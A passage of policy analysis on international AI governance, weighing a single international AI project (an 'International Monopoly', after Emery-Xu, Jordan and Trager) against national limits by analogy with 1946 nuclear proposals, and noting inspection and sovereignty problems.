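Some of these problems come from rival national projects, and a single international project might avoid them. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) calls this an International Monopoly and notes that many scholars and policymakers preferred it in the early nuclear era. A 1946 American government report proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run the dangerous plants. Inspectors could then treat any mine or plant outside the authority's control as a warning sign, without having to work out what its owners intended.

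Emery-Xu and colleagues expect an AI monopoly to have the same advantage, needing less invasive monitoring than limits on many separate developers, though it might erode national sovereignty. They look beyond ordinary limits because they find no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They conclude that it is too early to say whether a monopoly, verified limits or a non-proliferation agreement is most feasible.

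A monopoly would probably reduce the need for inspections less for AI than for uranium. Companies would still need large data centres to run the monopoly's models for their customers, and inspectors would still have to check that nobody was using them to train new models. Governments would also have to agree on where to put the project, who could give it orders and who could use its models first. The United States and China would each have to hand over its best models to a body it didn't control, a much greater sacrifice than accepting a limit on what its companies may train.
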